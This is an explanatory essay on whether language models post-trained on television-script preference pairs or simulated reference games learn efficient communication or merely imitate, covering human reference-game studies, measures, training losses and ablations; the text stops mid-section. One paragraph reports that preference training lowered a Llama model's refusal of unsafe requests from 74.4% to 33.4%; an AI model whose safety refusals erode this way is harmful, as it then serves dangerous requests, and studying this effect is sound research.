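# Whether post-trained language models learn to communicate efficiently or only imitate human conversation

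## What is being asked, and how shortening in conversation is measured

People who refer to the same thing several times in a conversation tend to use fewer words for it each time. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) give an example in *Referring as a collaborative process*. One student described abstract figures to another, who had to find them and put them in order. In the first round, the student describing them called one figure "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round it was "the person ice skating that has two arms", and from the fourth round on it was "the ice skater".

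The short version works because the two students share a history. Someone who joined at round six might not have known which figure it meant. Communicative efficiency means getting a message understood with the least combined effort from speaker and listener. A convention, sometimes called a conceptual pact, is a short, stable wording that a particular pair settles on.

Language models are programs trained to predict text, including many conversations in which people shorten their messages, but released models have mostly not shortened their own. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models that accept images, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and none became more efficient as a speaker without detailed instructions. Researchers have since trained models that do become more efficient. The question is whether such a model chooses shorter wording because it saves effort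 and the listener will still understand, or reproduces a pattern from human dialogue without taking effort into account.

The question comes from a remark by Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*. They trained two models on examples of shortening from television scripts, and the models then shortened in a guessing game that was nothing like a script. In their closing section, they note that human speakers form conventions because they have an incentive to reduce costs and increase utility. Models, they write, "have no awareness of these considerations" and instead "learn the data distribution better".

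This is an interpretation that their experiments on the trained models could not have confirmed or refuted, because none of them changed the penalty for each word or the reward for a correct guess. Hua and Artzi had already written that models "do not perceive the effort or cost" of communicating, to explain why models failed to shorten. A year later, much the same idea was applied to models that did shorten. If both statements are right, a model can shorten without perceiving effort or cost, so shortening alone is not evidence of whether it perceives them.

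The word "awareness" may also be too strong. Experiments can test whether a model's wording depends on how much effort a message takes and whether it succeeds, without settling whether the model is conscious of effort.

### The repeated reference game

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer reported the basic effect in 1964, with a figure that began as "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and could end as "martini". The usual form of the game goes like this:

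1. A speaker and a listener look at the same small set of items, commonly four to twelve, in different orders, so that "the third one" is no help.
2. The experimenter shows the speaker, privately, which item is the target.
3. The speaker describes it and the listener picks an item.
4. Both find out whether the pick was right.
5. Once every item has been the target, a new round starts with the same items.

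Some studies call the two players the director and the matcher. The items are often tangrams, figures made from the seven simple shapes of a Chinese puzzle. Tangrams are useful here because they have no ordinary names, so the pair has to invent some.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used a looser version, in which the speaker went through a whole board of twelve tangrams before the pair checked their results. Eight pairs played six rounds, talking freely across a screen. Speakers used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number fell most between the first and second rounds. The speaker's turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures, so listeners still understood the shorter descriptions.

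Their explanation was a principle of least collaborative effort, under which the two people minimise the work they do together, from the start of a reference until both accept it. This differs from the older idea that a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that identifies the item. A speaker in a hurry may offer a rough description and let the listener repair it, if that takes less work overall.

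Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs based one argument for this view on changes within a round. As the board filled up, fewer figures remained, so less description was necessary. Speakers used 4.6 fewer words with each position in the first round, but only 0.4 fewer in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that if speakers had only been giving as much information as the remaining choices required, the drop should have been the same in both rounds. They took the smaller drop as a sign that pairs now relied on descriptions they had already agreed on. That seems likely, though speakers were down to eight words per figure by then, which left little room for a large drop.

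*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports the same pattern in a single conversation. The pair used 54 words and six turns to describe a figure at first, 11 words and two turns by the third round, and four words and two turns by the sixth. *From Partners to Populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues), a review of this literature, describes how speakers who got a new, naive listener after six rounds went back to longer descriptions and then shortened them again. The short label is therefore specific to the pair, because a speaker who had merely grown tired of the long description would have had no reason to return to it.

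Eight pairs is a small sample. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, ran the game online with typed messages and analysed 83 pairs, each of which played 72 trials with twelve tangrams. Word counts again fell strongly. In the first round, listeners picked the wrong figure in 20% of trials when they had replied and 23% when they had not, which was not a significant difference. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on matching descriptions to abstract figures, cites a separate analysis that put first-round accuracy on this corpus at 78%, compared with 8.33% for random guessing. By the last round, most pairs were close to perfect accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues had excluded eight pairs for persistently poor accuracy, which slightly raises the reported results.

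The size of the corpus let them look at how the shortening happens:

- Speakers shortened a description more after a correct pick than after an error. The effect held for the figure in question and did not carry over to whichever figure came next.
- Words disappeared in grammatical chunks, such as a whole clause or prepositional phrase. Between the first round and the last, speakers dropped 94% of pronouns but only 59% of nouns.
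- Words that a speaker had first used for only one or a few figures were more likely to survive into the final label.
- Each pair's wording became more stable while different pairs drifted apart, so there was no single best label that everyone discovered.

Most of the shortening depends on having talked about the particular item before, rather than on people getting bored and typing less. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) controlled for boredom by showing 151 pairs ten tangrams. Five were the target in every round, and the other five were the target only once, at scattered points in the session. Boredom should shorten the descriptions of both kinds, but descriptions got shorter and accuracy rose selectively for the repeated tangrams.

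### Three measures

Message length is the simplest measure and serves as a proxy for effort. Most studies count words, but the text-only game of Hua and colleagues counts characters, and studies also differ in whose words they include. The 41 words reported in 1986 include everything the speaker said about a figure, over all turns. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts all the words in a round's dialogue. Its 32 human pairs sorted pictures of baskets over four rounds, and their total fell by about 75 words per round. Because the measures differ, such figures can show a trend within a study but are little help in comparing speakers' efficiency across studies.

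Length also doesn't measure the listener's effort, which may be high even when a message is quick to write. Partly for this reason, *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people took to pick an image as well as the number of words.

Studies use accuracy, the share of trials in which the listener picks the right item, as a proxy for success. Accuracy depends heavily on the items. With four photographs, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and human listeners in the games that Hua and Artzi reused reached 99.54%. When accuracy is already near 100%, it can show that a speaker has shortened messages without confusing the listener, but it can hardly show improvement.

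Word novelty measures how many new words a speaker uses when referring to the same item again. Hua and Artzi adapted it from word error rate, a standard way of comparing two strings of words. Their version counts inserted and substituted words but ignores deleted ones, because people drop words as a convention forms. If a speaker shortens "the ceramic vase with floral patterns" to "the ceramic vase", no word is new, so novelty is zero. If the next message is "the painted pot", two of its three words are substitutions. The novelty distance is then 2, and the novelty rate, which corrects for length, is two thirds.

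Hua and Artzi argue that new words make more work for the listener even when the message is short, because the listener has to check whether "the painted pot" is still the vase. That is plausible, but they did not measure listeners' effort.

No single measure is enough to show that communication has become more efficient. A speaker who repeats the first long description word for word gets perfect novelty scores but saves no words. One who invents a new two-word label every round does well on length but makes the listener work harder. Zeng and colleagues note that their own measure, the proportion of words carried over from the previous round, does not by itself imply efficiency. In their human pairs, this proportion showed no trend while the word count fell.

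The human baseline for the text-only game also calls for caution. Players described everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming them. By the sixth round, their descriptions were down to 17.3 characters, with a novelty distance of 0.38. But Hua and colleagues had first removed the 35.5% of their 200 participants whose wording kept changing, reasoning that they had probably misread the instructions as a demand for variety. That may well be right, but it means the baseline participants were selected partly by their novelty scores, so the low final figure describes people who form conventions rather than everyone who played. Participants earned a bonus for each correct pick and nothing for brevity, so the pay does not explain why they shortened their descriptions.

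### What each stage of training contains

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make some outputs more probable and others less. The stages of training differ in where the favoured outputs come from.

The first stage of training is next-word prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Over billions of examples, this amounts to minimising the sum of −log p(next word | preceding text). A model trained on many conversations could therefore learn to assign a high probability to "the ice skater" in round six, after longer versions in earlier rounds.

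The transcript contains the student's words but not the effort of producing them. It does contain some evidence of why messages vary in length. A longer description usually follows when a listener asks "which one?", for example, and a good predictor can learn that pattern too. Prediction alone could therefore produce a model that lengthens its messages when the listener is confused, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to effort.

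Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of calculation to a smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing a context with the output the trainers want. This concentrates the model on one sort of behaviour. Each example endorses one output but gives no information about the alternatives. If the approved way to mention a vase again is "the ceramic vase", the example doesn't show whether the phrase is good because it is short, because it reuses familiar words, or because it is enough for this listener to identify the vase.

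Preference optimisation works with pairs. For one context x there is a preferred output and a dispreferred one, and training makes the first more likely and the second less so. The usual yardstick for an output y is

r(y) = β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under a frozen copy from before, and β a constant that sets the scale. Training pushes r up for the preferred output and down for the other. Some methods work on the gap between the two, while the one Hua and colleagues chose acts on each separately.

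A preference pair carries more information than a single example. If the preferred message is "the ceramic vase" and the dispreferred one is "the ceramic vase with floral patterns", the two differ only in the extra words. But a model could learn from this pair that shorter messages are always better, that they are better for a second mention, or that they are better as long as the listener can still find the vase.

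The way the preference pairs are made therefore matters. Hua and colleagues took theirs from human dialogue and preferred whatever wording the scriptwriter used. Vaduguru and colleagues took theirs from games between models and preferred the shortest message that the listener model had understood. Their labels depend on both length and success, which makes the model more likely to learn to weigh the two. But the weighing happens in the program that builds the pairs, so the model might instead learn a simpler habit that gives the same results.

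### Three accounts of a model that shortens

There are at least three things that a model which shortens might have learned.

- On the imitation account, it reproduces the shortening found in its training data, with no regard to cost or success.
- On the rule account, it has learned a general habit, such as "shorten re-mentions" (a re-mention is any reference to an item after the first in the same conversation). The habit transfers to new settings, but it does not weigh cost against success.
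- On the goal account, the model does weigh cost against success, and would change its wording if either changed.

The remark by Hua and colleagues rules out the third account, and its reference to a data distribution favors the first. But their finding that the habit carried over from television scripts to a guessing game fits the second account at least as well as the first.

What "weighing" means is easier to see in a formula:

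U(message) = chance of success − λ × cost

U is the utility of a message, and a speaker who follows the formula picks the message with the highest U. The chance of success is the probability that this listener, with this shared history, picks the right item. Cost is the effort the message takes, usually measured by its length in words. λ (lambda) is how much chance of success a speaker will give up to save one unit of cost. If λ is 0.01 per word, an extra word is worth adding only when it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point.

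Under the formula, messages get shorter even if λ stays the same. In the first round, the listener might not know what "the ice skater" refers to, so the words about the arms raise the chance of success enough to outweigh the penalty for adding them. By the sixth round, the listener knows the label. The extra words then add almost nothing to the chance of success but carry the same penalty, so the short message is best.

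Theorists of human conversation use a close relative. In *From Partners to Populations* the speaker's utility for a message u about an object o is

U(u; o) = (1 − w) · log L(o | u) − w · c(u)

where L(o | u) is the probability that an imagined listener picks o on hearing u, c(u) is the cost, and w, between 0 and 1, sets how much cost matters. Dividing through by (1 − w) gives the simpler formula again, with λ = w / (1 − w) and the logarithm of success in place of success itself. The logarithm makes near-certain failure very expensive. This speaker also chooses with some randomness: better messages are more probable, but the best one does not always win.

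Vaduguru and colleagues start from the same trade-off between success and message length, but they don't reduce it to a single score because that would require searching through many ways of combining the two, some of them hard to optimise. They use preference pairs instead, which only require judging which of two messages is better. In effect, the pairs rank success first and length second, so the researchers don't have to choose a λ.

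On conversations like those in the training data, the three accounts predict the same behaviour. In ordinary dialogue, later mentions are shorter, listeners mostly understand them, and a word takes about as much effort at the end of a conversation as at the start. A model that copies this pattern, one that follows the rule "shorten re-mentions" and one that maximises U will all produce much the same messages. The model that maximises U shortens because the shorter message is the better choice in those conversations. Falling length, steady accuracy and low word novelty are therefore compatible with all three accounts.

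Sensitivity to mistakes also does not show that a model has learned to communicate efficiently. Human speakers shorten less after the listener has picked the wrong item, so a model trained on human dialogue could do the same by imitation. It could also follow a rule that includes the exception ("shorten re-mentions unless the last one failed"). These explanations predict different behavior only when the effort or success of communication changes in a way that the training data did not contain, for instance when long messages take no more effort than short ones or when a label that used to work stops working.

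## Models trained on television dialogue

Hua and colleagues wanted ordinary language models to shorten what they say, as people do. They further trained Google's Gemma-2 (nine billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.1 (eight billion) on pairs of lines from television scripts. This training included no guessing game, no penalty for length, and no check that a listener had understood. If a model can learn to shorten just by imitating human dialogue, these models should do so.

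### Turning scripts into preference pairs

Hua and colleagues took their 2,000 scripts from *SummScreen* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of nearly 27,000 transcripts of television episodes for research on summarising. The transcripts come from two fan sites, one of which covers soap operas, and include speakers' names and short descriptions of scenes and actions. Most of the shows in the collection are dramas.

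To find cases of shortening, Hua and colleagues first needed to know which phrases refer to the same thing. They used a coreference model from *Seq2seq is All You Need for Coreference Resolution* (Zhang, Wiseman and Stratos, 2023), which reads a document and writes out tags that group all the phrases for one thing into a reference chain. In a scene from the sitcom *Frasier*, for example, a stage direction has a character reading "Dr. Mary's book", and a later direction mentions only "the book". They then used rules of thumb to pick out chains that looked like convention formation, and built 21,241 preference pairs from them.

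In 11,106 of these pairs, the preferred line has a shorter re-mention. In the same scene, Frasier, who hosts a radio show, says he will co-host "the Seattle Christmas parade" the next night. He then signs off with "see you at the parade", which is the preferred line. The dispreferred line is identical except that it ends with "see you at the Seattle Christmas parade", so the model can learn only from the two extra words.

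In the other 10,135 pairs, the preferred line uses a full first mention instead of a shortened one. Without these pairs, a model could get every pair right by always preferring the shorter line, and it might then introduce new things too briefly. With both kinds of pair in the data, preferring the shorter line is right only 52% of the time. To do better, the model has to treat first and later mentions differently.

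Training on these pairs is very close to training the model on the rule "shorten re-mentions". A speaker who weighed effort against the chance of being understood would also get the pairs right, because someone who hasn't heard of the parade needs the full name. But the pairs contain no information about whether anyone understood. "The parade" would still be the preferred wording if half the audience had lost track. A scriptwriter also writes both sides of the conversation, so characters tend to misunderstand each other only when it serves the story.

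Another problem with scripts, Chen and colleagues point out, is that transcripts may leave out details that viewers get from the pictures and sound. For example, a short phrase may be clear on screen because the camera is pointing at the object. The model is trained on the phrase without the picture, so some of its examples may show people saying less for reasons unrelated to what they said before.

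### The marker and the two losses

Hua and colleagues trained the models in two stages. The first stage taught them to produce a marker, a new token that means roughly "a re-mention comes next", just before the phrase itself. The model therefore has to predict that it is about to refer to something again before it generates the words. In the parade example, the marker comes before both the short phrase and the long one, so it shows where the re-mention is but not how long it should be.

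This stage was short, with at most 300 updates of 16 examples each. Ordinary fine-tuning would have pulled all of the model's wording towards television dialogue, so Hua and colleagues added a term to prevent this:

loss = cross-entropy on the marker + ω · JSD(trained model, original model)

Cross-entropy is the −log p of next-word prediction, and here it trains the model where to put the marker. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are by comparing each with the average of the two, and it is zero when they are identical. Hua and colleagues set ω to 20, which made the two terms about the same size. The model should therefore learn to place the marker while its other word choices change little.

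The second stage was preference optimisation on the pairs. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, uses the loss

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(dispreferred) )

where r is the log-ratio yardstick from the previous section and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss depends only on the gap between the two lines. The gap can widen while both lines become less likely, as long as the dispreferred one falls faster.

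Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can make the opposite of the preferred response more likely. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained a Llama model to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect gets stronger as the model's internal representations of the two responses become more similar, so training a model to prefer one of two versions of Frasier's line that differ by two words looks like an obvious risk.

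Hua and colleagues used a different loss, APO-zero, from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*:

−σ( r(preferred) ) + σ( r(dispreferred) )

Each line now has its own term. Training raises the probability of the preferred line above its original value and lowers that of the dispreferred line. Suppose training doubles the probability of "see you at the parade" and halves that of the longer version. With β = 0.1, the value that Hua and colleagues used, r is about +0.07 for the first and −0.07 for the second, and the loss falls from 0 to about −0.035. The push is strongest at the start and weakens as the probabilities move away from their original values.

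D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred outputs are better than what the model would write by itself. That fits here, since untrained models rarely shorten. They also found that models learn more from pairs whose two outputs differ in few ways. When a stronger model lightly revised a Llama model's own answers, training on the pairs raised the Llama model's score on a general benchmark by up to 7.65 points. When the stronger model wrote new answers from scratch, training with the same loss lowered the score. They attribute this to the model learning from any difference between the two outputs, relevant or not.

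The parade pair has few irrelevant differences for a model to exploit, but it can still be interpreted in more than one way. The preferred phrase is shorter, but it also avoids repeating the first mention word for word, which matters for what the model learned.

### The word game

The first test was a repeated reference game with words in place of pictures. The speaker and listener see four cards, for example "laundry basket", "cleaning bucket", "dustpan" and "kitchen broom". The speaker has to describe the target without using any word on the cards. Each game has six rounds, for a total of 24 trials. Hua and colleagues chose items with similar meanings so that the game would be hard enough.

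The speaker was instructed to write a description of at most 15 words that would distinguish the target from the other items. The instructions included no other request for brevity. When the listener picked the wrong item, the speaker was also told which one it had picked. The listener was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

People played the same game as speakers, with the same model listening, without being told to be brief. Hua and colleagues averaged each person's word novelty distance over the last three rounds, used a statistical model to sort the 200 people into three groups, and excluded the least consistent group, which made up 35.5% of speakers. The excluded speakers were also wordier and ended up less accurate, though they started at about the same accuracy as everyone else. In a pilot study with 49 pairs of people, the same cut-off put 30.6% of the games in this group, and the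 remaining games closely matched those with GPT-4o mini. So the artificial listener probably did not distort the human baseline much, but in both studies about a third of speakers failed to settle on a wording.

Hua and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the original Gemma and Llama off the shelf. None became more efficient, and their messages often got longer. After training, Gemma's messages shortened from 42.1 characters in the first round to 31.0 in the sixth (26%), and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6 (14%). Both models ended with a novelty distance below 1, meaning they changed less than one word per message on average. People did better, finishing at 17.3 characters and a distance of 0.38.

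In the first round, listeners understood the trained models slightly less often than the original models. Accuracy then rose as the messages got shorter, and ended close to the original models' accuracy. Some of this improvement may be due to the listeners, which also saw the earlier rounds and could learn from them what each description meant.

Hua and colleagues went through 30 games to see how speakers shortened their messages:

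| Speaker | Dropped a phrase | Rephrased | Switched to a new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| Trained Gemma | 62% | 11% | 26% |
| Trained Llama | 43% | 35% | 21% |

Frasier drops a phrase from the description of the parade. In one game, Gemma first called a kettle "the metal thing with the handle that you put water in" and finished with "the pot". In an example of rephrasing, the description of a waterbed changed from "the mattress that is filled with liquid" to "the liquid-filled mattress". A speaker who switches features describes something else about the item, for example that a hammer is for building things instead of for fixing things around the house.

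The models and people dropped different kinds of words. Adjectives made up 33% of the words Gemma dropped, compared with 7% for people, mostly because Gemma used more of them in the first round (1.5 per message, compared with 0.5 for people). Llama also started with more nouns, at 2.7 per message compared with 1.5 for people. Part of the models' apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from dropping words that most people would never have used.

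The most obvious failure was that a model sometimes didn't shorten its descriptions at all. In one game, the trained Gemma called a bowl "the round, open container, bigger than a cup" six times in a row. Llama sometimes kept changing its description instead. It described a smartphone as a device for talking and playing games, then for watching videos, then for taking pictures, without settling on a label.

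Another important failure was vagueness. All the models sometimes produced messages that fitted the target but did not single it out. In one example, the trained Gemma called the laundry basket "the big, open container with the handle", and the listener picked the cleaning bucket. Gemma repeated the description word for word in the next round, and by the fourth round had shortened it to "the container with the handle", which is even less specific.

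However, the listener identified the basket correctly every time after that first error. It had presumably learned from feedback, and Gemma was by then calling the bucket "the yellow container". So this may have become a working convention, although a new listener would still have had trouble with it, as with many human conventions.

The trained Gemma was the only model that sometimes invented locations for the items. In one game it described a washer dryer as "the appliance that cleans clothes", and the listener understood. By the fifth round the description had become "the thing that is on the left", and in the sixth it was "the thing that is on the right". The listener chose the wrong item both times. The cards had no fixed positions, and the model had been told not to use position. The new messages were also two words longer than the one that had worked. The training scripts, which are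 full of rooms and furniture, may have caused the mistake, but that is a guess.

### The document task

The second test was closer to ordinary chatbot use. It used conversations from *doc2dial* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2020), a set of about 4,800 dialogues in which a user asks for information from a public-service document. These dialogues are very different from soap opera, but they are not quite natural conversations, because Feng and colleagues planned the course of each one from the structure of the document and then had crowd workers write the lines.

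Hua and colleagues gave the model the document, the relevant passage and the conversation so far, and had it write the assistant's next line. In one case, a user who wants to open a snowmobile dealership asks what size "our official registered dealer sign" has to be, and a good answer can just say "your sign". Models do not always refer back to the same thing as the human writer did, so the researchers often supplied the human's line up to that reference and had the model continue from there.

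GPT-4o then judged which of two lines used shorter phrases for things already mentioned. Hua and colleagues counted a difference of two characters or less as a tie. They labelled 200 comparisons themselves, and their labels agreed substantially with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.749, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

In 481 direct comparisons, the trained Gemma was more concise than the original 121 times and less concise 45 times, with 299 ties. The trained Llama won 135 and lost 46, with 291 ties. In the remaining few cases, the judge could not decide. Hua and colleagues also compared each model with the human writer. Their competence rate is the share of decided comparisons in which the model was at least as concise:

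| Model | Model more concise | Human more concise | Tie | Competence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma | 109 | 97 | 259 | 79.1% |
| Original Gemma | 88 | 130 | 244 | 71.9% |
| Trained Llama | 90 | 114 | 257 | 75.3% |
| Original Llama | 83 | 160 | 227 | 66.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 168 | 220 | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 192 | 203 | 59.0% |

The competence rate is somewhat generous because it counts ties, about half of all comparisons, in the model's favour. Without ties, training raised Gemma's win rate against the human writer from 40% to 53% and Llama's from 34% to 44%, so both models improved on either measure. The original Gemma and Llama were already ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and training widened that lead.

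However, the judge measured brevity, not whether a reader would understand. If a model referred to the sign as "it" and left the reader wondering what "it" was, the judge could still have counted that as a win. The test can show that the tendency to shorten carried over to service conversations, but not whether the models shortened too much. The trained Gemma was more concise than the human writer slightly more often than the reverse, and these counts don't show whether that was an improvement.

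The training did little damage to the models' other abilities. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, Gemma gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.8. For comparison, a version of Llama that Nvidia trained for mathematics and reasoning lost 6.3.

### Which parts of the training mattered

Hua and colleagues also trained versions of each model with parts of the method removed. The most informative result comes from the versions that were only fine-tuned, without the marker or the preference pairs. These models learned to predict the scriptwriters' lines, including the shorter re-mentions. In the word game, they repeated their first message over and over. In the document task, their competence rates were 67.9% for Gemma and 64.3% for Llama, both lower than before fine-tuning.

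This is hard to reconcile with the imitation account. If a model shortens its wording because it has learned to predict human dialogue better, then learning to predict human dialogue should have been enough to produce this shortening.

In an earlier experiment, Hua and Artzi took 54 transcripts of people playing a picture game over several rounds and made a second version of each, in which the speaker repeats the first-round messages in every later round. Two open models assigned a higher probability to the repetitive version than to what people had actually said in all 54 cases. Language models tend strongly to continue a repetition once it has started. By round three, the prompt already contains two descriptions of the same item, and copying one of them is an easy way to continue.

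The preference pairs directly counter this tendency. The dispreferred line about the parade is what a model would write if it copied the first mention, and training makes that line less likely. Fine-tuning only raises the probability of the short phrase and gives no example of what to avoid. This explanation fits the results, but Hua and colleagues did not test it separately, for example by using dispreferred lines that were long but not copied.

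Preference training on the pairs alone was not enough either. Gemma reached 80.5% in the document task, slightly better than with the full method, and Llama reached 74.7%, but the habit did not carry over to the word game. Gemma's messages got longer, and Llama's wording stayed unstable, with a novelty distance of 1.5 in the last round. Accuracy fell by up to 8%.

Removing only the marker lowered the competence rate to 74.9% for Gemma and 71.7% for Llama and made both models worse at the game. Removing the divergence term had a similar effect. Llama's messages were then shorter than with the full method, but they did not get shorter during the game. Llama started with a fairly short description and repeated it almost word for word, with lower accuracy.

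The marker's contribution is some evidence for the rule account, because a marker that means "a re-mention comes next" is what a model would need to apply the rule "shorten re-mentions" in a new setting. It is less obvious why the marker would matter so much to a model that chose its words by what the listener needs. I would not put too much weight on this, because even a speaker who weighs effort against success has to keep track of what they have mentioned, and the marker may make that easier to learn.

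### Asking untrained models to be brief

Training may seem like a lot of work for something that one could just ask for. Hua and colleagues tried this with the four off-the-shelf models in the word game, using increasingly specific prompts:

1. They told the models that every token has a cost, so they should use a shorter message if it was enough to identify the target. The messages hardly got shorter over the game.
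2. They added a hint to think about how the amount of information needed might change over the rounds. Gemma, Llama and Claude now shortened to varying degrees, but their wording was much less consistent than people's.
3. They told the models to make their expressions "shorter and shorter every round". This worked for length, but Gemma, GPT-4o and Claude kept bringing in new words.
4. They explained how to shorten, step by step: take the important words from earlier messages, avoid new ones, and stop changing the message once it can't get any shorter. This finally produced messages that were both short and stable.

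The researchers also tried explaining convention formation to the models in general terms and giving examples of phrases that get shorter. With this help, only Claude's wording in the word game was about as consistent as people's. In the document task, Gemma's competence rate rose only from 71.9% to 73.9%, and Claude's only from 63.8% to 68.2%. The trained Gemma reached 79.1% without the explanation or examples.

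Hua and Artzi had seen the same pattern with pictures. When they told GPT-4 to shorten its messages, it described one picture as "construction bridge with a concrete mixer truck underneath", then "bridge construction", then "overpass work" and finally "concrete mixer". A person describing the same picture started with "dirty truck going towards the bridge" and ended with "dirty truck".

Newer models behave in much the same way. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 describe baskets to each other. When told to be "concise but informative", the models used an average of 1,251 and 710 words per round, respectively, and cut back only modestly over five rounds. When told to use descriptions of one or two words in later rounds, they used 63% and 76% fewer words in total. The two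 prompts also differed in other ways, such as the output format, so the one-or-two-word instruction may not explain all of the difference.

The models can evidently write short, consistent descriptions, since they do so when someone spells out the procedure. They don't work out the procedure from the goals alone. The first prompt in the word game is the most relevant here because it states both goals, which are to identify the target and to save tokens. A speaker who acted on both would need no further hint that an item described three times needs less description. However, this result is about untrained models, and it may partly reflect how strongly the instruction influenced them. Telling a model to save tokens is different from training it with a penalty for using them.

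### Copying, rule or goal

The transfer from scripts to the other two tasks is good evidence against plain copying. People in television dramas call things by their names, but the speaker in the word game can't name the item and has to invent a description, in a rigid format with numbered trials and feedback. No script contains a kettle that is first called "the metal pot with the handle" and then "the pot". The models must have learned something general enough to apply to phrases they had just made up.

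A broader version of the imitation account could still fit these results. Both models were trained on an enormous amount of text before training on these scripts, and the extra training may have brought out a pattern they had already learned, which would help explain why about 21,000 pairs were enough. But if "imitation" includes applying a general pattern to new material in a new kind of task, it is hardly different from the rule account.

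The remark that the models "learn the data distribution better" also seems slightly inaccurate for this training. It describes fine-tuning, which failed on its own. The preference stage raises the probability of one line and lowers that of another, often one that no scriptwriter wrote. The model learns a contrast between two ways of mentioning something again, which is also closer to learning a rule than to matching how often people use each phrase.

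The training gave the models no goal of balancing successful communication against length, because it had no listener who could succeed or fail and no penalty for using more words. Vaduguru and colleagues, a team that includes Hua and Artzi, later added both to the training signal. Zeng and colleagues similarly say that optimisation induced the television models' behaviour, which did not emerge from interaction with a partner.

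Scriptwriters, however, choose wording that an audience can follow. A model could in principle learn to make the same trade-off from enough examples, much as someone can learn what a chess player is aiming for by watching the moves. Whether that happened has to be judged from the models' behaviour.

The invented locations are the worst sign. Gemma replaced "the appliance that cleans clothes", which had worked, with "the thing that is on the left", which was longer and wrong. The new description is worse however one weighs length against success. A milder case occurs even in one of the games that Hua and colleagues present as a success. Gemma had shortened its description of a butter dish to "the square thing", which the listener understood, but then went back to "the square thing that holds the yellow food".

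The vague messages are weak evidence that training made the models shorten their messages without regard to the listener, because the original models produced vague messages too. They do show that training did not fix the problem. The same is true of the game in which Gemma repeated a failed description of the laundry basket.

In one possible counterexample, the trained Llama described a steam iron as "the thing you hang your shirts on to dry", which is a clothesline, and the listener got it wrong. In the next round Llama called it "the tool you use to make your shirt smooth", and the listener got it right. A speaker who cared about being understood would make the same correction. But people in scripts also correct themselves, and off-the-shelf models made the same kind of mistake and received feedback too, so the correction may not be a result of the television training.

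Hua and colleagues chose each of these games as an illustration, and it would be more useful to know how often each behavior occurs. The rule account still seems to me the best fit, mainly because the preference pairs distinguish only between first and later mentions. A simple check would be to tell the trained models that every token has a cost and see whether they shorten their messages further. Hua and colleagues gave these models only the standard prompt.

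## Models trained on success and word count, without human dialogue

The television-script models learned from pairs in which the preferred line was always the scriptwriter's, whether or not anyone would have understood it. Vaduguru and colleagues instead trained models on games in which a listener could guess wrong and shorter messages counted as better. The models learned to shorten their messages even though their training data contained no conversations in which people do so, which suggests that a model doesn't need such examples in its extra training.

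### The simulated games

The speaker and the listener both started as Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that accepts images. Vaduguru and colleagues used the version that Google had not yet trained to follow instructions. The two models played games with four similar pictures, and each picture was the target once in each of five rounds, for a total of 20 trials. Each trial went like this:

1. The speaker saw the pictures, the target and the history of the game, and produced four alternative messages.
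2. The listener saw the same pictures and history, without the target, and made a guess for each message.
3. A program found the shortest message that had led to a correct guess. It paired this message, as the preferred one, with every message that was longer or had led to a wrong guess.
4. The program picked one of the four messages at random, added it and the listener's guess to the history, and went on to the next trial.

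Because the pick is random, the histories include both failed and successful messages. If all four messages fail, the trial produces no pairs.

Vaduguru and colleagues simulated 500 games with photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned pictures, and 400 with tangrams. They then trained the speaker on the pairs of messages with Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the two messages in each pair instead of widening it without limit.

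This rule doesn't require choosing λ, the loss in chance of success that is acceptable for saving one word, but it still implies a trade-off. Suppose a three-word message works in 60% of the situations that look alike to the speaker, while a six-word message always works. When both are among the samples, the short message wins the comparison 60% of the time, so training makes it more likely. The speaker would then give up 40 percentage points of success to save three words, whereas a λ of 0.01 per word would justify giving up at most three points. In this simple case, training favors the short message whenever it works more than half the time, no matter how many words it saves.

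Real samples vary more than this, and the speaker can learn to tell some of the situations apart. But the rule penalizes risky short messages less than "success first, length second" suggests.

### Keeping human shortening out of the data

The speaker needed an example game to show it the format, so Vaduguru and colleagues built one from COCO captions. They mentioned each picture at most once to avoid giving the speaker repeated references to copy. The caption writers had not seen the other pictures in the game or any earlier descriptions.

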